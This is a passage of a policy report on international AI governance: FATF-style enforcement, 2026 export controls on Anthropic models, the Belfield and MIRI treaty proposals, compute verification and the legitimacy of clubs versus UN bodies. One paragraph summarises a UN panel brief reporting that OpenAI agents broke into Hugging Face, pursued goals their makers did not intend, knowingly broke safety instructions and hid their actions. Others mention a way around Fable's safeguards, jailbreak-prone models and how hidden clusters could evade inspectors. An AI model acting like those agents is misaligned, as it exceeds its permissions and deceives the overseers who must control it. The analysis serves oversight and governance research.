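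The evidence that listing changes laws is better. Morse (2019) found in *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* that listed countries were quicker to criminalize terrorist financing, but passing a law is easier than stopping the money.

The costs fall heavily on poorer countries, which make up most of the grey list. When banks withdraw, they hurt importers, charities and families who depend on money from relatives abroad, none of whom are responsible for the faulty laws. Rich countries with serious faults can avoid the list. In 2016 assessors gave the United States the lowest grade for its rules on identifying the real owners of companies, but the FATF never listed it. In 2024 the FATF decided that it would not normally prioritize the least developed countries for review unless they posed a significant risk. This should reduce the harm, but it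 does not make the largest members easier to punish.

### Who could do the banks' job in AI

A club of AI regulators could copy the recommendations, the assessments and the lists without much difficulty. Finding firms to do what the banks do would be harder. These firms would have to supply something developers need, lose little by refusing to supply it, and face punishment themselves if they ignored a bad grade.

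Cloud companies supply the computing power that many developers need, so they could help enforce limits. But Amazon, Google and Microsoft dominate the cloud business, and they also build advanced models or have invested in companies that do. To enforce limits, they would often have to act against themselves or their best customers.

Chip suppliers have even more power. According to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024), many steps in the supply chain for advanced AI chips have only one to three companies, while each of the sensitive goods that nuclear suppliers control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. This concentration makes a ban on sales easier to enforce, but it also means that a supplier would lose much of its revenue by dropping a leading developer. Suppliers would presumably do so only if a government ordered them to, which would be an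 export control rather than market pressure.

Insurers and business customers resemble banks more closely. A hospital can buy a different model, and an insurer can refuse to cover a developer with a failing grade. Governments could give both a reason to act on grades by making them share liability for damage, much as bank regulators punish banks. But customers have no influence over a model that its developer uses only internally, and a grade would be of little use while institutes still get different scores from the same test. For now, governments would have to do most of the enforcement themselves.

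### Access to American models

A government can enforce a rule by giving those who follow it a selective benefit, something valuable that a club gives its members and can withhold from others. Access to the most advanced American models became an obvious candidate for such a benefit in June 2026.

On 12 June, Anthropic received a Commerce Department order to suspend foreign access to Fable 5 and a related model, Mythos 5. The order covered every foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone. It understood that the government was worried about a way around Fable's safeguards, but said the method had revealed only minor, known software flaws that other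 public models could also find.

The Next Web's *G7 leaders weigh a ‘trusted partners’ route to America’s top AI models* described this as probably the first export control on specific AI models rather than chips. When G7 leaders met in Evian from 15 to 17 June, they discussed a "trusted partners" scheme that would restore access for allies. Arab News' *G7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access to cutting-edge US AI models* cited sources who said that the partners could be countries or companies, and that the talks were mainly with Howard Lutnick, the US Commerce Secretary.

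The leaders do not seem to have agreed on the scheme, and no government appears to have published terms for trusted partners. In their joint statement, the leaders asked finance officials, regulators and cybersecurity experts to study the effects of frontier AI, according to iTnews' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI*. Bitter (2026) reports in *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7* that they did agree to share data and develop common standards for assessing models.

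On 26 June Lutnick used the same phrase when he exempted "certain trusted partners" from the controls on Mythos 5, as Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports. Anthropic announced that the government had approved the model for a set of American organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure, so the allies who had asked for the scheme were not the first to benefit. The directive ended on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) reports that Anthropic resumed work with the administration on an earlier plan to give Mythos to 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries. But the Commerce Department kept the power to withdraw access again. The White House also has a "trusted partner" programme that gives companies early access to models, but its membership rules are unclear, according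 to The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist*.

The episode showed that a government can withdraw access to a model within hours and that allies mind when it does. But it was badly designed as enforcement. The allies had broken no promise, and they regained access because Anthropic and its own government settled their differences. In the formula above, r was about as high as q, so compliance gave the allies no protection.

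Britain had a similar experience in September, when the White House wanted American officials to review new OpenAI and Anthropic models before Britain's institute could test them, according to Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*. By 11 October it had reversed this, according to a Telegraph report cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). In July, Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) had already called the American approach volatile.

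Such reversals also encourage allies to rely less on the benefit. At Evian, President Macron welcomed the American recognition that these models could be dangerous but called the restriction "in some regards strictly nationalist", according to Arab News' *Trump and G7 leaders discuss future of AI* (2026). Bitter describes a growing consensus among the other G7 members that dependence on the United States is a liability, and they are spending heavily to reduce it.

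A trusted-partners scheme could still support safety rules if it copied the FATF's openness. The United States and its partners would publish the conditions for access, such as protecting models from theft and reporting incidents. Assessors from several countries would judge whether a partner had met them, and a partner that failed would have time to correct the problem before losing any access.

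The American government would also need firmer legal authority. Mayer Brown notes that the Commerce Department had long treated remote use of cloud software as outside export controls, but its June letter treated access to a model as an export. A customer with employees in Canada sued. Congress was considering a bill that would let the department regulate remote access and settle whether it can stop foreigners from renting controlled chips through the cloud.

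### Why the benefits work better on some states than others

How much a state loses when it is cut off depends on its best alternative. A country that loses access to the leading American model can use an open-weight model that is some months behind. That lag hardly matters for translation, but it could matter a lot for finding software flaws before attackers do.

Advanced chips are harder to replace. Belfield points out that they are difficult to stockpile because new generations soon make them uncompetitive, so a state needs continuing supplies. Cloud access is easier to withdraw than chips that a state already has. Importing states, rather than suppliers, can withhold market access from foreign developers.

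These benefits give suppliers the most power over states that import nearly all their chips and models. A Gulf state with large data centres but no chipmaker or leading developer could lose far more from a ban than it would gain by hosting one prohibited project. Belfield expects importers such as the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia would resent such conditions, but they would have a strong reason to meet them.

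The United States is in the opposite position because its companies make the leading models and design most of the chips. The Netherlands, Taiwan, Japan and South Korea could in theory withhold equipment, chip manufacturing or memory. Belfield doubts that allies could use these resources against a purely American project, partly because the East Asian states rely on American protection. Penalizing the United States would cost the countries involved much more than the $3 billion in the example, and the US government knows this.

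China is hard to influence for a different reason. Export controls on advanced chips already apply to it, so they cannot deter a new breach. The American government could instead reward verified limits by relaxing the controls, but that would be politically difficult. The controls have also given China a reason to develop its own chips, which makes the offer less valuable each year.

The history of nuclear weapons suggests that pressure alone would not bring a major rival into an agreement. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 works, discusses why the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy. On one account, the Soviets saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 became possible after each superpower was vulnerable to the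 other and both wanted to stop more states from getting the bomb. On this view, the United States and China would each first have to see limits as in its own interest. Inspections could then reassure each that the other was complying.

### Two proposed agreements

Treaty proposals usually combine inspections with benefits that only members receive. *Keep the Future Human* (2023), for example, proposes that signatories restrict outsiders' access to advanced hardware and let an international agency read the amount of computation directly from the chips. Two other proposals are detailed enough to compare clause by clause.

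Belfield's proposal has two parts, modelled on the IAEA and the NPT. An International AI Agency would set common safeguards and check whether national regulators applied them. Under a Secure Chips Agreement, the countries that make advanced chips would sell them only to states that met those safeguards. The aim is to let frontier development continue under supervision.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, has drafted a treaty to halt progress towards AI much more capable than humans, possibly for decades. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), who present the draft in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, believe that such AI could cause human extinction. The United States and China would lead the agreement through an Executive Council.

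Both proposals measure training by the number of arithmetic operations it takes, which is easier to define in advance than a model's capabilities. The draft treaty measures computing capacity using the H100, a widely used Nvidia chip, as its unit.

| | Belfield | Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| **Thresholds** | Extra scrutiny under national law above 10^26 operations | A ban above 10^24 operations; advance approval and monitoring above 10^22 |
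| **Chips covered** | The most advanced chips, tracked in a registry | Any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s |
| **Inspections** | Remote checks first; later, audits of randomly chosen chips in the largest data centres | Continuous checks at declared sites; up to 20 challenge inspections per country each year |
| **Penalties** | No imports of advanced chips until the state complies | More monitoring, loss of hardware, sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotage or military force |
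| **Exit** | No withdrawal clause | 12 months' notice; the state must first give up or disable its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment |

Belfield's penalty is credible because the suppliers already restrict exports and could restore them once a state complied. But he thinks the agency is more likely to be a group of American allies than to include China. Without China, it could stop a small country from becoming a haven for careless developers, but it would not slow the race between the United States and China.

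Scher and colleagues propose a treaty that would give countries 120 days to move every covered cluster to a declared site. American and Chinese inspectors would both have to attend any training run above 10^22 operations and approve it in writing. The treaty would also ban research into more efficient training, since better methods would let a developer do more while staying under the limit.

Scher and colleagues' system for challenge inspections, which are visits to suspicious sites at short notice, has a serious weakness because the Executive Council must approve each inspection by consensus. The council's first two members are the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the executive council vote against it within 12 hours. Scher and colleagues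 partly make up for this by protecting whistleblowers and forbidding parties to interfere with one another's satellites and other means of surveillance.

The final penalty, the use of force, is the hardest to threaten credibly because carrying it out could do the most harm to the treaty's own members. States might believe that members would disable a data centre in a weak country, but attacking one in the United States or China would risk nuclear war. Scher and colleagues expect leaders who understood the danger to be willing to use limited force. Someone who thinks a breach could kill everyone might accept almost any risk to stop it. But a government that breaks the treaty probably doesn't believe this, and it may doubt that its rivals believe it.

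The exit clause has the same problem. A state that wants to leave to race has a strong incentive to keep its chips, and if it refuses to surrender them, the other states can only impose the penalties they would have used for a breach.

### What inspectors could check with present technology

Inspectors could already find the largest data centres, which are conspicuous and use a lot of power. Scher and colleagues think that intelligence agencies could probably find sites with the computing power of about 10,000 H100s. They are unsure about sites with 1,000 and expect those below 100 to be quite difficult to find. The times in the table follow from their assumption that each chip runs at half its maximum speed using 8-bit numbers.

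| Size of hidden cluster | Chance of finding it | Time to reach 10^24 operations | Time to reach 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 H100s | Very good | 3 hours | 12 days |
| 10,000 H100s | Probably good | 28 hours | 4 months |
| 1,000 H100s | Unclear | 12 days | 3 years |
| 100 H100s | Probably poor | 4 months | 32 years |
| 16 H100s | Very poor | 2 years | 200 years |

An agreement that limits compute to 10^26 FLOP could rely mainly on watching large sites, because a cluster small enough to hide would take years to reach that limit. A limit of 10^24 FLOP is much harder to police, since 100 hidden chips could reach it in four months.

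The higher limit would not stay useful for long, though. Scher and colleagues cite a trend in which the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^26 operations today would take 10^24 in a little over four years. Belfield expects the threshold to rise so that it covers only the largest models, but a threshold meant to prevent a particular capability would have to fall.

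An inspector can in principle locate an individual chip by sending it a coded challenge and timing the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds cannot be more than 1,000 kilometres away. A smuggler can delay the reply but cannot make it arrive sooner. The method does not show what the chip is doing.

Inspectors have several partial methods for checking what chips are doing. Training a large model needs much faster connections between chips than running a finished one, so inspectors could limit those connections. They could also measure power use, install cameras and repeat a sample of the declared work to see whether the results match. Scher and colleagues think inspectors would initially need continuous physical access, because an owner could probably defeat purely remote monitoring.

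Chips with built-in controls would make this less intrusive. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that it would take two to five years to develop controls that could withstand secret tampering by a capable state. As of late 2025, they knew of no significant progress. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a worldwide system for halting large training runs but acknowledges that some of the mechanisms, especially those that require hardware changes, are not ready.

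One assumption behind the draft treaty already looks out of date. Scher and colleagues allowed existing models to keep running partly because, in August 2025, those models did not seem capable of speeding up AI research substantially. But METR's later study attributed most of Anthropic's recent acceleration to help from AI. Inspectors might therefore have to check what finished models are working on as well as whether anyone is training new ones. This is harder, and Scher and colleagues warned that it would become more so as models improved.

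### Breach and withdrawal under nuclear safeguards

The nuclear regime has inspectors, a nearly universal treaty and a route to the UN Security Council. Some states have still broken its rules, though most have kept them. The NPT has 191 parties, and only four states beyond the five it recognises as nuclear powers now have nuclear weapons: India, Pakistan and Israel, which never joined, and North Korea, which joined and then left.

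Iraq was a party to the NPT and accepted inspections, but inspectors mostly checked the sites it had declared. They discovered the extent of its secret weapons programme only after the 1991 Gulf War. The IAEA then drew up an additional agreement that gives inspectors wider access, but each state chooses whether to accept it. Iraq's case is a reason to look for undeclared AI chips as well as count declared ones.

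Inspectors noticed the problem early in North Korea. In 1992 they found that the country's account of its plutonium did not match their measurements, and in February 1993 the IAEA demanded access to two more sites. North Korea refused and gave the three months' notice that the NPT requires for withdrawal. It suspended the withdrawal one day before it was due to take effect, revived it in January 2003 and tested a bomb in October 2006. The Security Council imposed sanctions after the test, more than thirteen years after the refused inspection, but North Korea kept its weapons.

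Iran stayed in the treaty while building undeclared facilities, which an opposition group exposed in 2002. The Security Council imposed sanctions in 2006, and Iran accepted strict limits in 2015 in return for relief from them. The United States left that deal in 2018 although inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was complying. Iran thus lost the promised benefit while keeping its side of the deal, much as American allies lost access to Fable and Mythos without having broken any rule. Iran then exceeded the limits. Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025.

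South Africa is a better precedent. It built six bombs in secret, dismantled them, joined the NPT in 1991 and let inspectors examine its records and sites. It had already decided to disarm, and the inspections made that decision believable to others.

The IAEA's inspectors did their job in North Korea, but the Security Council's members could not agree on a response that would change the country's behaviour. Members of an AI agreement would have much less time to respond, so they would need to settle in advance what happens in the first days after a refused inspection. For example, chip deliveries could stop automatically until the inspectors get in.

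## Judging whether the arrangement is legitimate

An automatic halt to chip deliveries would hurt hospitals and universities as well as the government that refused the inspectors. If that government had no say in the rule, it could reasonably ask what right the members had to set it.

The members could defend themselves on three grounds: those affected agreed to the rule or at least had a voice in it, the members made the rule fairly and openly, and the rule protects people. Political scientists, following Fritz Scharpf and Vivien Schmidt, call these input, throughput and output legitimacy.

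A body's legitimacy can be strong on one ground and weak on another. A few competent regulators might protect everyone without asking for anyone's consent, while a forum of 193 states can listen to every government and still fail to protect people. New bodies have no results yet, so they have to rely mostly on consent and procedure.

### Six checks

Most of what a reader needs to judge a body is public, or conspicuously missing:

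- who may join, on what terms, and who decides
- who writes the first draft
- whether the body publishes its papers
- whether outsiders can object
- who pays, and on what conditions
- whether anyone can show that the work made people safer.

The checks on membership and drafting are about consent. Those on publication, objections and money are about procedure, and only the last check is about results. The table applies all of them to the Network and to the UN's two AI bodies, a scientific panel and a yearly meeting of governments.

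| Check | The Network | UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| **Joining** | Ten members, unchanged since 2024; apparently no public criteria for new ones | All UN member states may attend the Dialogue; the General Assembly appoints the panel's 40 experts |
| **Drafting** | The institutes, which built their 2026 guidance on an American draft | The experts write the reports; the Dialogue's co-chairs summarise the discussion |
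| **Publication** | Guidance and test results, but not the discussions behind them | Reports, briefs and livestreamed sessions |
| **Objections** | No formal route, though NIST took public comments on its own draft | Governments can respond at the Dialogue but cannot change the panel's text |
| **Money** | Each government pays for its own institute | Existing UN resources |
| **Results** | Better measurement | None that anyone has shown yet |

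The Network does poorly on joining. Counting all the EU's members, it covers 35 of the UN's 193 states and about one in seven of the world's people. Kenya is its only African member, and the Network has no members from Latin America or South Asia.

This matters little while the Network's guidance is voluntary. It would matter much more if the United States made following the guidance a condition of access to its models, because a Brazilian company could then lose access over a test that no Brazilian helped write. A body with more power over outsiders should therefore meet a higher standard on these checks.

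### How the UN set up its panel

An advisory group proposed the UN bodies in September 2024. *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, from the American think tank CSIS, describes how governments accepted the idea that month in the Global Digital Compact, then held negotiations led by Spain and Costa Rica for most of a year. The General Assembly set up both bodies by consensus in August 2025 and excluded military uses of AI from their remit.

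The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reviews existing research and does none of its own. It must report every year on the risks, opportunities and impacts of AI, and it can publish shorter briefs in between. Governments can discuss the findings at the Global Dialogue, which alternates between Geneva and New York.

The hardest argument was over how independent the panel should be. *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (Council on Foreign Relations, 2026) is an insider's account by Tony Oweke, who had represented 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI. Those countries wanted governments to have some administrative link to the panel and a larger part in nominating experts. Rich countries opposed any channel for government influence.

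Both sides had a point. The developing countries asked for more consent, and the rich countries asked for a procedure that politicians could not manipulate. The rich countries mostly won. In the UN's climate panel, the IPCC, governments help choose the questions and approve the summary for policymakers, which makes it harder for them to disown the findings later. But an IPCC assessment takes six or seven years, which is far too long for AI.

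Secretary-General António Guterres proposed forty experts for the UN's scientific panel on AI after an open call for candidates. On 12 February 2026 the General Assembly approved them by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against. LexisNexis' *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on impact of artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that the United States objected strongly. The experts come from every region and serve in a personal capacity. They first met on 3 March, with Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa as co-chairs.

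The panel does less well on its internal rules. Oweke points out that governments could not agree on detailed principles, so they passed a vague resolution that did not settle how the panel would adopt rules of procedure. The IPCC's member governments decide such matters together, including how to handle conflicts of interest. Four of the UN panel's forty members work mainly for large American technology firms. That is not many, and a panel with no industry experts would know less about how companies build models. But readers should be able to find out who stands aside when the panel writes about a member's employer or its competitors.

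### The first report, the Geneva meeting and the first brief

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) published its preliminary report in July, about four months after its first meeting. It covers seven areas, from the science of AI to its effects on society. IISD, a research institute that follows UN meetings, said the report's main warning was that current safeguards cannot keep pace with the growth in capabilities. The co-chairs called the report a common baseline for all governments, not only those of the few countries that develop AI, according to Mila, the Montreal research institute that Bengio founded.

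Governments discussed the findings in four groups of themes at the first Global Dialogue, held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, reported that Guterres drew attention to the speed of AI development, the concentration of power over it and the persuasiveness of AI-generated falsehoods. The Dialogue cannot make binding rules, so its main product was a shared discussion of one body of evidence. The United Nations (2026) had announced in June that the next meeting would be in New York in May 2027. It lists four offices and agencies in the Dialogue's joint secretariat, which may make it hard to tell who is responsible for following anything up.

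The panel's first brief, published on 21 September, examined the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents about two months earlier. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the experts found that the agents had a goal their makers did not intend, the ability to pursue it and an environment that let them. The immediate lesson was that OpenAI had overlooked basic cybersecurity. The experts were more worried that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they are doing. They did not predict a severe loss of control, but they did not find that uncertainty reassuring.

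The brief was useful, and no government had to approve it. But briefs go through less scientific review than the annual reports, and the panel released this one unedited to have it ready for the leaders arriving in New York.

The United States rejects the whole arrangement. It let the founding resolution pass by consensus, but a month later Michael Kratsios rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI. No American official attended the Dialogue's launch, though Microsoft and Meta did. CSIS thinks the American refusal greatly reduces the Dialogue's relevance in the near term, which seems right, since the leading developers answer to the US government. The refusal makes the Dialogue less likely to be effective, but the states that chose to take part have still consented to it. There is also plenty of demand for such a forum. The Center on International Cooperation notes that AI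 came up in 128 of 194 speeches at the General Assembly's 2026 debate, up from five speeches four years earlier.

### Did wider appointment make a difference?

The International AI Safety Report does a similar job for a smaller group. Governments at the Bletchley summit commissioned it in November 2023. They nominate advisers, but Bengio and his writers decide what goes in, and the British institute provides the staff. More than 100 experts contributed to the 2026 edition, and 29 countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU backed it, according to FoxxeLabs' *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The United States supported the previous edition but not this one, so its objections cannot be only to the UN.

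The Safety Report covers the capabilities and risks of general-purpose AI and how to manage them, while the UN panel also covers opportunities and economic effects. The General Assembly told the panel to cover these subjects before anyone had chosen its members, so its wider membership does not explain the difference. Bengio leads one project and co-chairs the other, so their assessments of loss of control are not independent of each other.

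The UN panel's wider appointment seems to have changed its wording less than one might expect. Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, traces the panel's definition of AI to earlier versions from the OECD and the EU. He argues that the forty experts moved the people who build these systems even further into the background by trying to be neutral. He acknowledges that they elsewhere blame harm mainly on "design and deployment decisions", which makes his title too strong. But his history of the definition shows that a panel appointed by nearly the whole world started from language that mostly rich countries had written.

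The difference in timing is clearer. The Safety Report's interim edition came out six and a half months after the Bletchley summit, while the UN panel's preliminary report came out 21 months after the Global Digital Compact. The experts worked quickly, perhaps because they could draw on the earlier reports. Most of the delay came from negotiating the mandate and choosing members, which should not hold up the next report.

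No government appears to have changed a rule because of either report. The General Assembly appointed the panel's experts, and they can present their findings to every government on that basis. This may give the panel influence in countries that had no part in the summits' report, but there is no evidence of that yet.

### The objection to rules made by a few

China has argued against small groups for years. At the UN in September 2025, its representative warned that AI governance could become "a game of the club of wealthy nations", and Fu Cong made a similar criticism of small circles a year later. Many developing countries agree with the main point. At a Security Council meeting in December 2024, Algeria, Sierra Leone and Guyana asked for arrangements that developing countries would help design as equals, according to Digital Watch's *9821st meeting* (2024).

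Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2025), in *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance*, give the fullest version of the argument. They led a study for the World Internet Conference, a Chinese-led organisation, with contributors from Alibaba, Tencent and several foreign universities. They argue that AI risks cross borders, national rules cannot contain them and no country can remain unaffected. They therefore want a framework centred on the UN, with wider representation and more equal access to AI.

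The premise is hard to dispute after an American company's agent entered an Australian government database. It supports a right to be heard, and probably a right to be warned. It gives weaker support to an equal vote on every technical question, since someone can have a strong claim to be protected from a faulty reactor without having a claim to design the inspection manual.

China also has an interest in the argument. CSIS thinks China sees the UN as a place to blunt American leadership and win influence, particularly while the United States is withdrawing. That is probably true, but it does not make the developing countries' complaint wrong. They also want computing power, skills and access to models, which a group that deals only with safety tests cannot offer. Some will join a small group if invited. Sierra Leone, which had asked to be an equal architect, signed the Paris Call two years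 later.

### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China has meanwhile founded its own treaty body. The Chinese foreign ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) records that representatives of 29 countries, including Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan and Kazakhstan, signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. Guterres attended. Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) reports that Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam signed two weeks later. By 9 November, the foreign ministry counted 38 founding members, according to the business news service Yicai (2026).

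The agreement needs only three ratifications. The Standing Committee of China's National People's Congress ratified it on 6 November, and Russia's government accepted it on 18 November, according to the Russian news service Vesti (2026). No third ratification seems to have followed by early December, so the organisation did not yet legally exist. But two states had completed the process in 18 weeks, while the Council of Europe convention had one ratification after 25 months. Light duties probably helped, as with the 1986 convention on nuclear accidents.

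Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, has gone through the founding text article by article. His account answers several of the checks.

Any state may apply to join the organisation, and the members' Council decides on applications without published criteria. This makes it formally more open than the Network. It is weaker on drafting, since Magliveras describes it as a project that one state devised and has so far carried out. The headquarters will be in Shanghai.

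The Council must seek consensus, but if that fails it can decide by two-thirds of the members present and voting. Two-thirds of all members must attend. With the original 29 members, 20 would have to attend and 14 could carry a vote (Magliveras gives 13, which is just short of two-thirds). With 38 members, the figures are 26 and 18. Fewer than half the members could therefore adopt a decision, but no single state, including China, would have a veto. If the organisation starts with only three members, two of them could meet and make its decisions.

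Members will pay according to a scale borrowed from the Universal Postal Union. Companies and individuals may also contribute, if the Council approves and the money does not distort the organisation's purposes. A Chinese developer could help fund a body whose functions include coordinating technical standards. This may be harmless, but outsiders can judge that only if the Council discloses the contributions and their terms.

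The agreement names only two organs, the Council and a secretariat, so civil society groups have no guaranteed way to object, though the organisation may create one later in its rules of procedure. In CEIAS's *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), Michael Caster of the free-speech group ARTICLE 19 warns that China will use the organisation to make state control of information look like normal AI governance. Veronika Blablová, a researcher at CEIAS, thinks it mostly brings together training and cooperation that China already offers to developing countries. She adds that it could improve safety if it led to stricter testing of Chinese models, some of which are easier to jailbreak than comparable Western ones.

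Blablová's reading fits the text better for now. The members have promised to cooperate on risks, standards and access only for civilian AI, and Magliveras describes no inspectors and no limits on developers. The organisation has a stronger legal form than any of the clubs but does not yet do any of the four safety jobs. Not all of its members treat it as a rival to Western groups. Kazakhstan, Kenya and South Africa signed both this agreement and the Call for Control, and Kenya also belongs to the Network.

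### What clubs can say for themselves

Governments with frontier developers have a special responsibility, because only they can license, inspect or stop those companies at home. They also bear most of the burden of a limit. This gives them a good claim to a larger share in writing the rules, but it doesn't justify excluding everyone else.

Weighted votes are a possible compromise. Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* mentions ITER, the international fusion project, where the EU has about 45% of the votes and no other member has much more than 10%. Forethought also notes that the International Seabed Authority, which has no weighted voting, failed to get the United States to join. An AI body could openly give more votes to the states with leading developers. Smaller states might resent this, but they could see how much influence they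 had, unlike in an informal group where a few members settle matters beforehand.

Another defence is that universal bodies give a veto to governments with poor records on human rights or safety. They do so only when they decide by consensus, as the clubs also do. The General Assembly can vote, and it appointed the scientific panel over American objections. But where consensus is required, 193 governments are likely to reach a much weaker agreement than ten similar ones would. Chatham House sees a danger that UN talks on AI will settle on the lowest common denominator, a criticism others had already made of the Global Digital Compact. Majority voting removes the veto, but governments that censor their own citizens could then outvote those that do not.

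Defenders of clubs have a stronger argument when they say that ratification alone does not make a treaty democratic. China's published decision to ratify the Shanghai agreement is a single sentence. In Russia, the prime minister signed a government order. The European Parliament held a recorded vote on the Council of Europe convention, and civil society representatives had taken part in the negotiations. The level of public debate depended on each state's institutions, not on the treaty form. But this argument does little to show that clubs are more democratic, because their declarations usually reach no parliament.

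### Companies that sign beside governments

Companies signed the Paris Call alongside governments, which creates a problem that neither the UN bodies nor the Shanghai organisation has. The Dutch list has as many companies as governments. Sierra Leone, with about eight million people, has the same standing there as Synthesia, a London firm that makes AI video.

The practical case for having companies sign is strong. They have to carry out most of the promises, and a treaty would reach them only through national laws that the United States has not passed. Once a company has signed, its customers and staff can cite its promises if it breaks them. Governments also need the companies' knowledge. Chatham House notes that the £100 million Britain committed to its institute over two years is less than the major private laboratories spend in a week.

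That gap in resources is also the main argument against including companies as equals. A company that takes part as an equal can shape the rules it will later have to follow, and officials may lack the knowledge to notice. Nobody elected it, and its directors answer to shareholders. If rules need its agreement, the public gets only as much protection as the company will accept. Smaller competitors and the people a failure would harm are mostly absent. CSIS noticed a similar worry among some developing countries at the launch of the Global Dialogue, where being present gave American technology firms a separate route to influence.

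The International Labour Organization shows that private interests can have a formal place in a treaty body. Each member state sends four delegates, two for the government, one for employers and one for workers, and each delegate votes separately. This model only partly carries over to AI. Trade unions already existed to balance the employers, but no organisation represents everyone an AI agent might harm, and the few frontier developers are much easier to organise than the public.

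A company needs nobody's permission to promise outside tests of its own models, and there is little harm in making that promise beside a president. But for rules that bind others, the limits suggested earlier for a standards forum make sense. Companies would comment in public, and only public authorities would vote.

### Does legitimacy make anyone comply?

The best evidence that legitimacy affects compliance comes from studies of individuals. For *Why People Obey the Law* (1990), the psychologist Tom Tyler interviewed almost 1,600 people in Chicago and about half of them again a year later. Those who thought the police and courts were legitimate reported breaking fewer laws, even after he allowed for how likely they thought they were to be punished. Fair treatment explained much of that belief. But he relied on people's own reports of their behaviour.

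In *Institutions and Behavior* (2010), Dal Bó, Foster and Putterman tested whether having a say in a rule changes how people behave under it. Their subjects played the prisoner's dilemma in small groups and voted on whether to penalise players who refused to cooperate. A computer sometimes ignored the vote and chose for them at random. Players cooperated more under the penalty when their group had chosen it than when the computer had imposed it, even after accounting for how each player had voted. The payoffs were the same, so having a say seems to have changed behaviour directly.

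Laboratory findings about students may not apply to governments, and there is much less evidence about governments. States that consider a body legitimate often agreed with its aims already, so their compliance may not show that legitimacy has any effect. The Financial Action Task Force clearly shows that legitimacy is not necessary for compliance. Most of the countries that follow its rules are not full members and had little part in writing them, and many changed their laws because banks might otherwise have avoided doing business there. This kind of pressure works best on what assessors can see, such as a new law.

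Legitimacy is therefore likely to matter most where information is easiest to hide from inspectors. A government can open its largest data centre to them under threat and still conceal a dangerous test result. Where concealment is easy, as with many AI incidents, the system depends on members wanting it to work, and they will probably want that more if they helped design it.

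## Moving from a club to a treaty, or running both

Common advice to governments is to begin with a small club and turn it into a treaty later, when more states are ready to help write the rules. Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, suggest that a small group start work while global talks continue. This may be the only way to get an agreement soon. It also gives the global talks an "outside option", because a state that holds out for better terms knows that the others can go ahead without it. But this threat works only if a state loses something by staying out. A state outside a club that controls chips may lose its supplies, but a club that compares test scores has less leverage because outsiders can read its guidance online.

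Informal arrangements sometimes become treaties. In 1989 two UN agencies set up a voluntary procedure that let governments refuse imports of certain hazardous chemicals. In 1992 governments agreed to aim for a binding version by 2000. They adopted the Rotterdam Convention in 1998, and it entered into force in 2004. The voluntary procedure kept running until then, so importing countries did not have to wait fifteen years for protection.

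Other clubs never become treaty bodies. The Basel Committee has worked without a treaty since 1974 and the Financial Action Task Force since 1989, presumably because their members get what they want without one. Founders who want their club to lead to a treaty should therefore say so in writing at the start.

### Three ways to combine them

A club can be the first stage of a treaty, do the technical work for one, or work alongside other bodies with no plan to merge. The table gives one reasonable set of founding terms for each arrangement.

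| | Club as first stage | Club as technical arm | Several bodies side by side |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Definitions** | Terms such as "serious incident", worded so that a treaty can copy them | Which test results have legal effect | One glossary and one incident scale for all the bodies |
| **Entry** | Published conditions that any state can meet | A seat for every party, including those without an institute | Published conditions for each body |
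| **Review date** | Treaty talks open on a fixed date unless two thirds of members vote to delay them | Institutes revise the thresholds at least once a year | A joint yearly meeting looks for jobs that nobody is doing |
| **Trigger** | A confirmed serious incident brings the talks forward | A test result starts the clock on a pause | A job left undone after two reviews goes to a new body |
| **Sign of failure** | The date passes and members issue another declaration | Institutes vote as their governments' interests require | A developer gets conflicting instructions, or a victim gets no warning |

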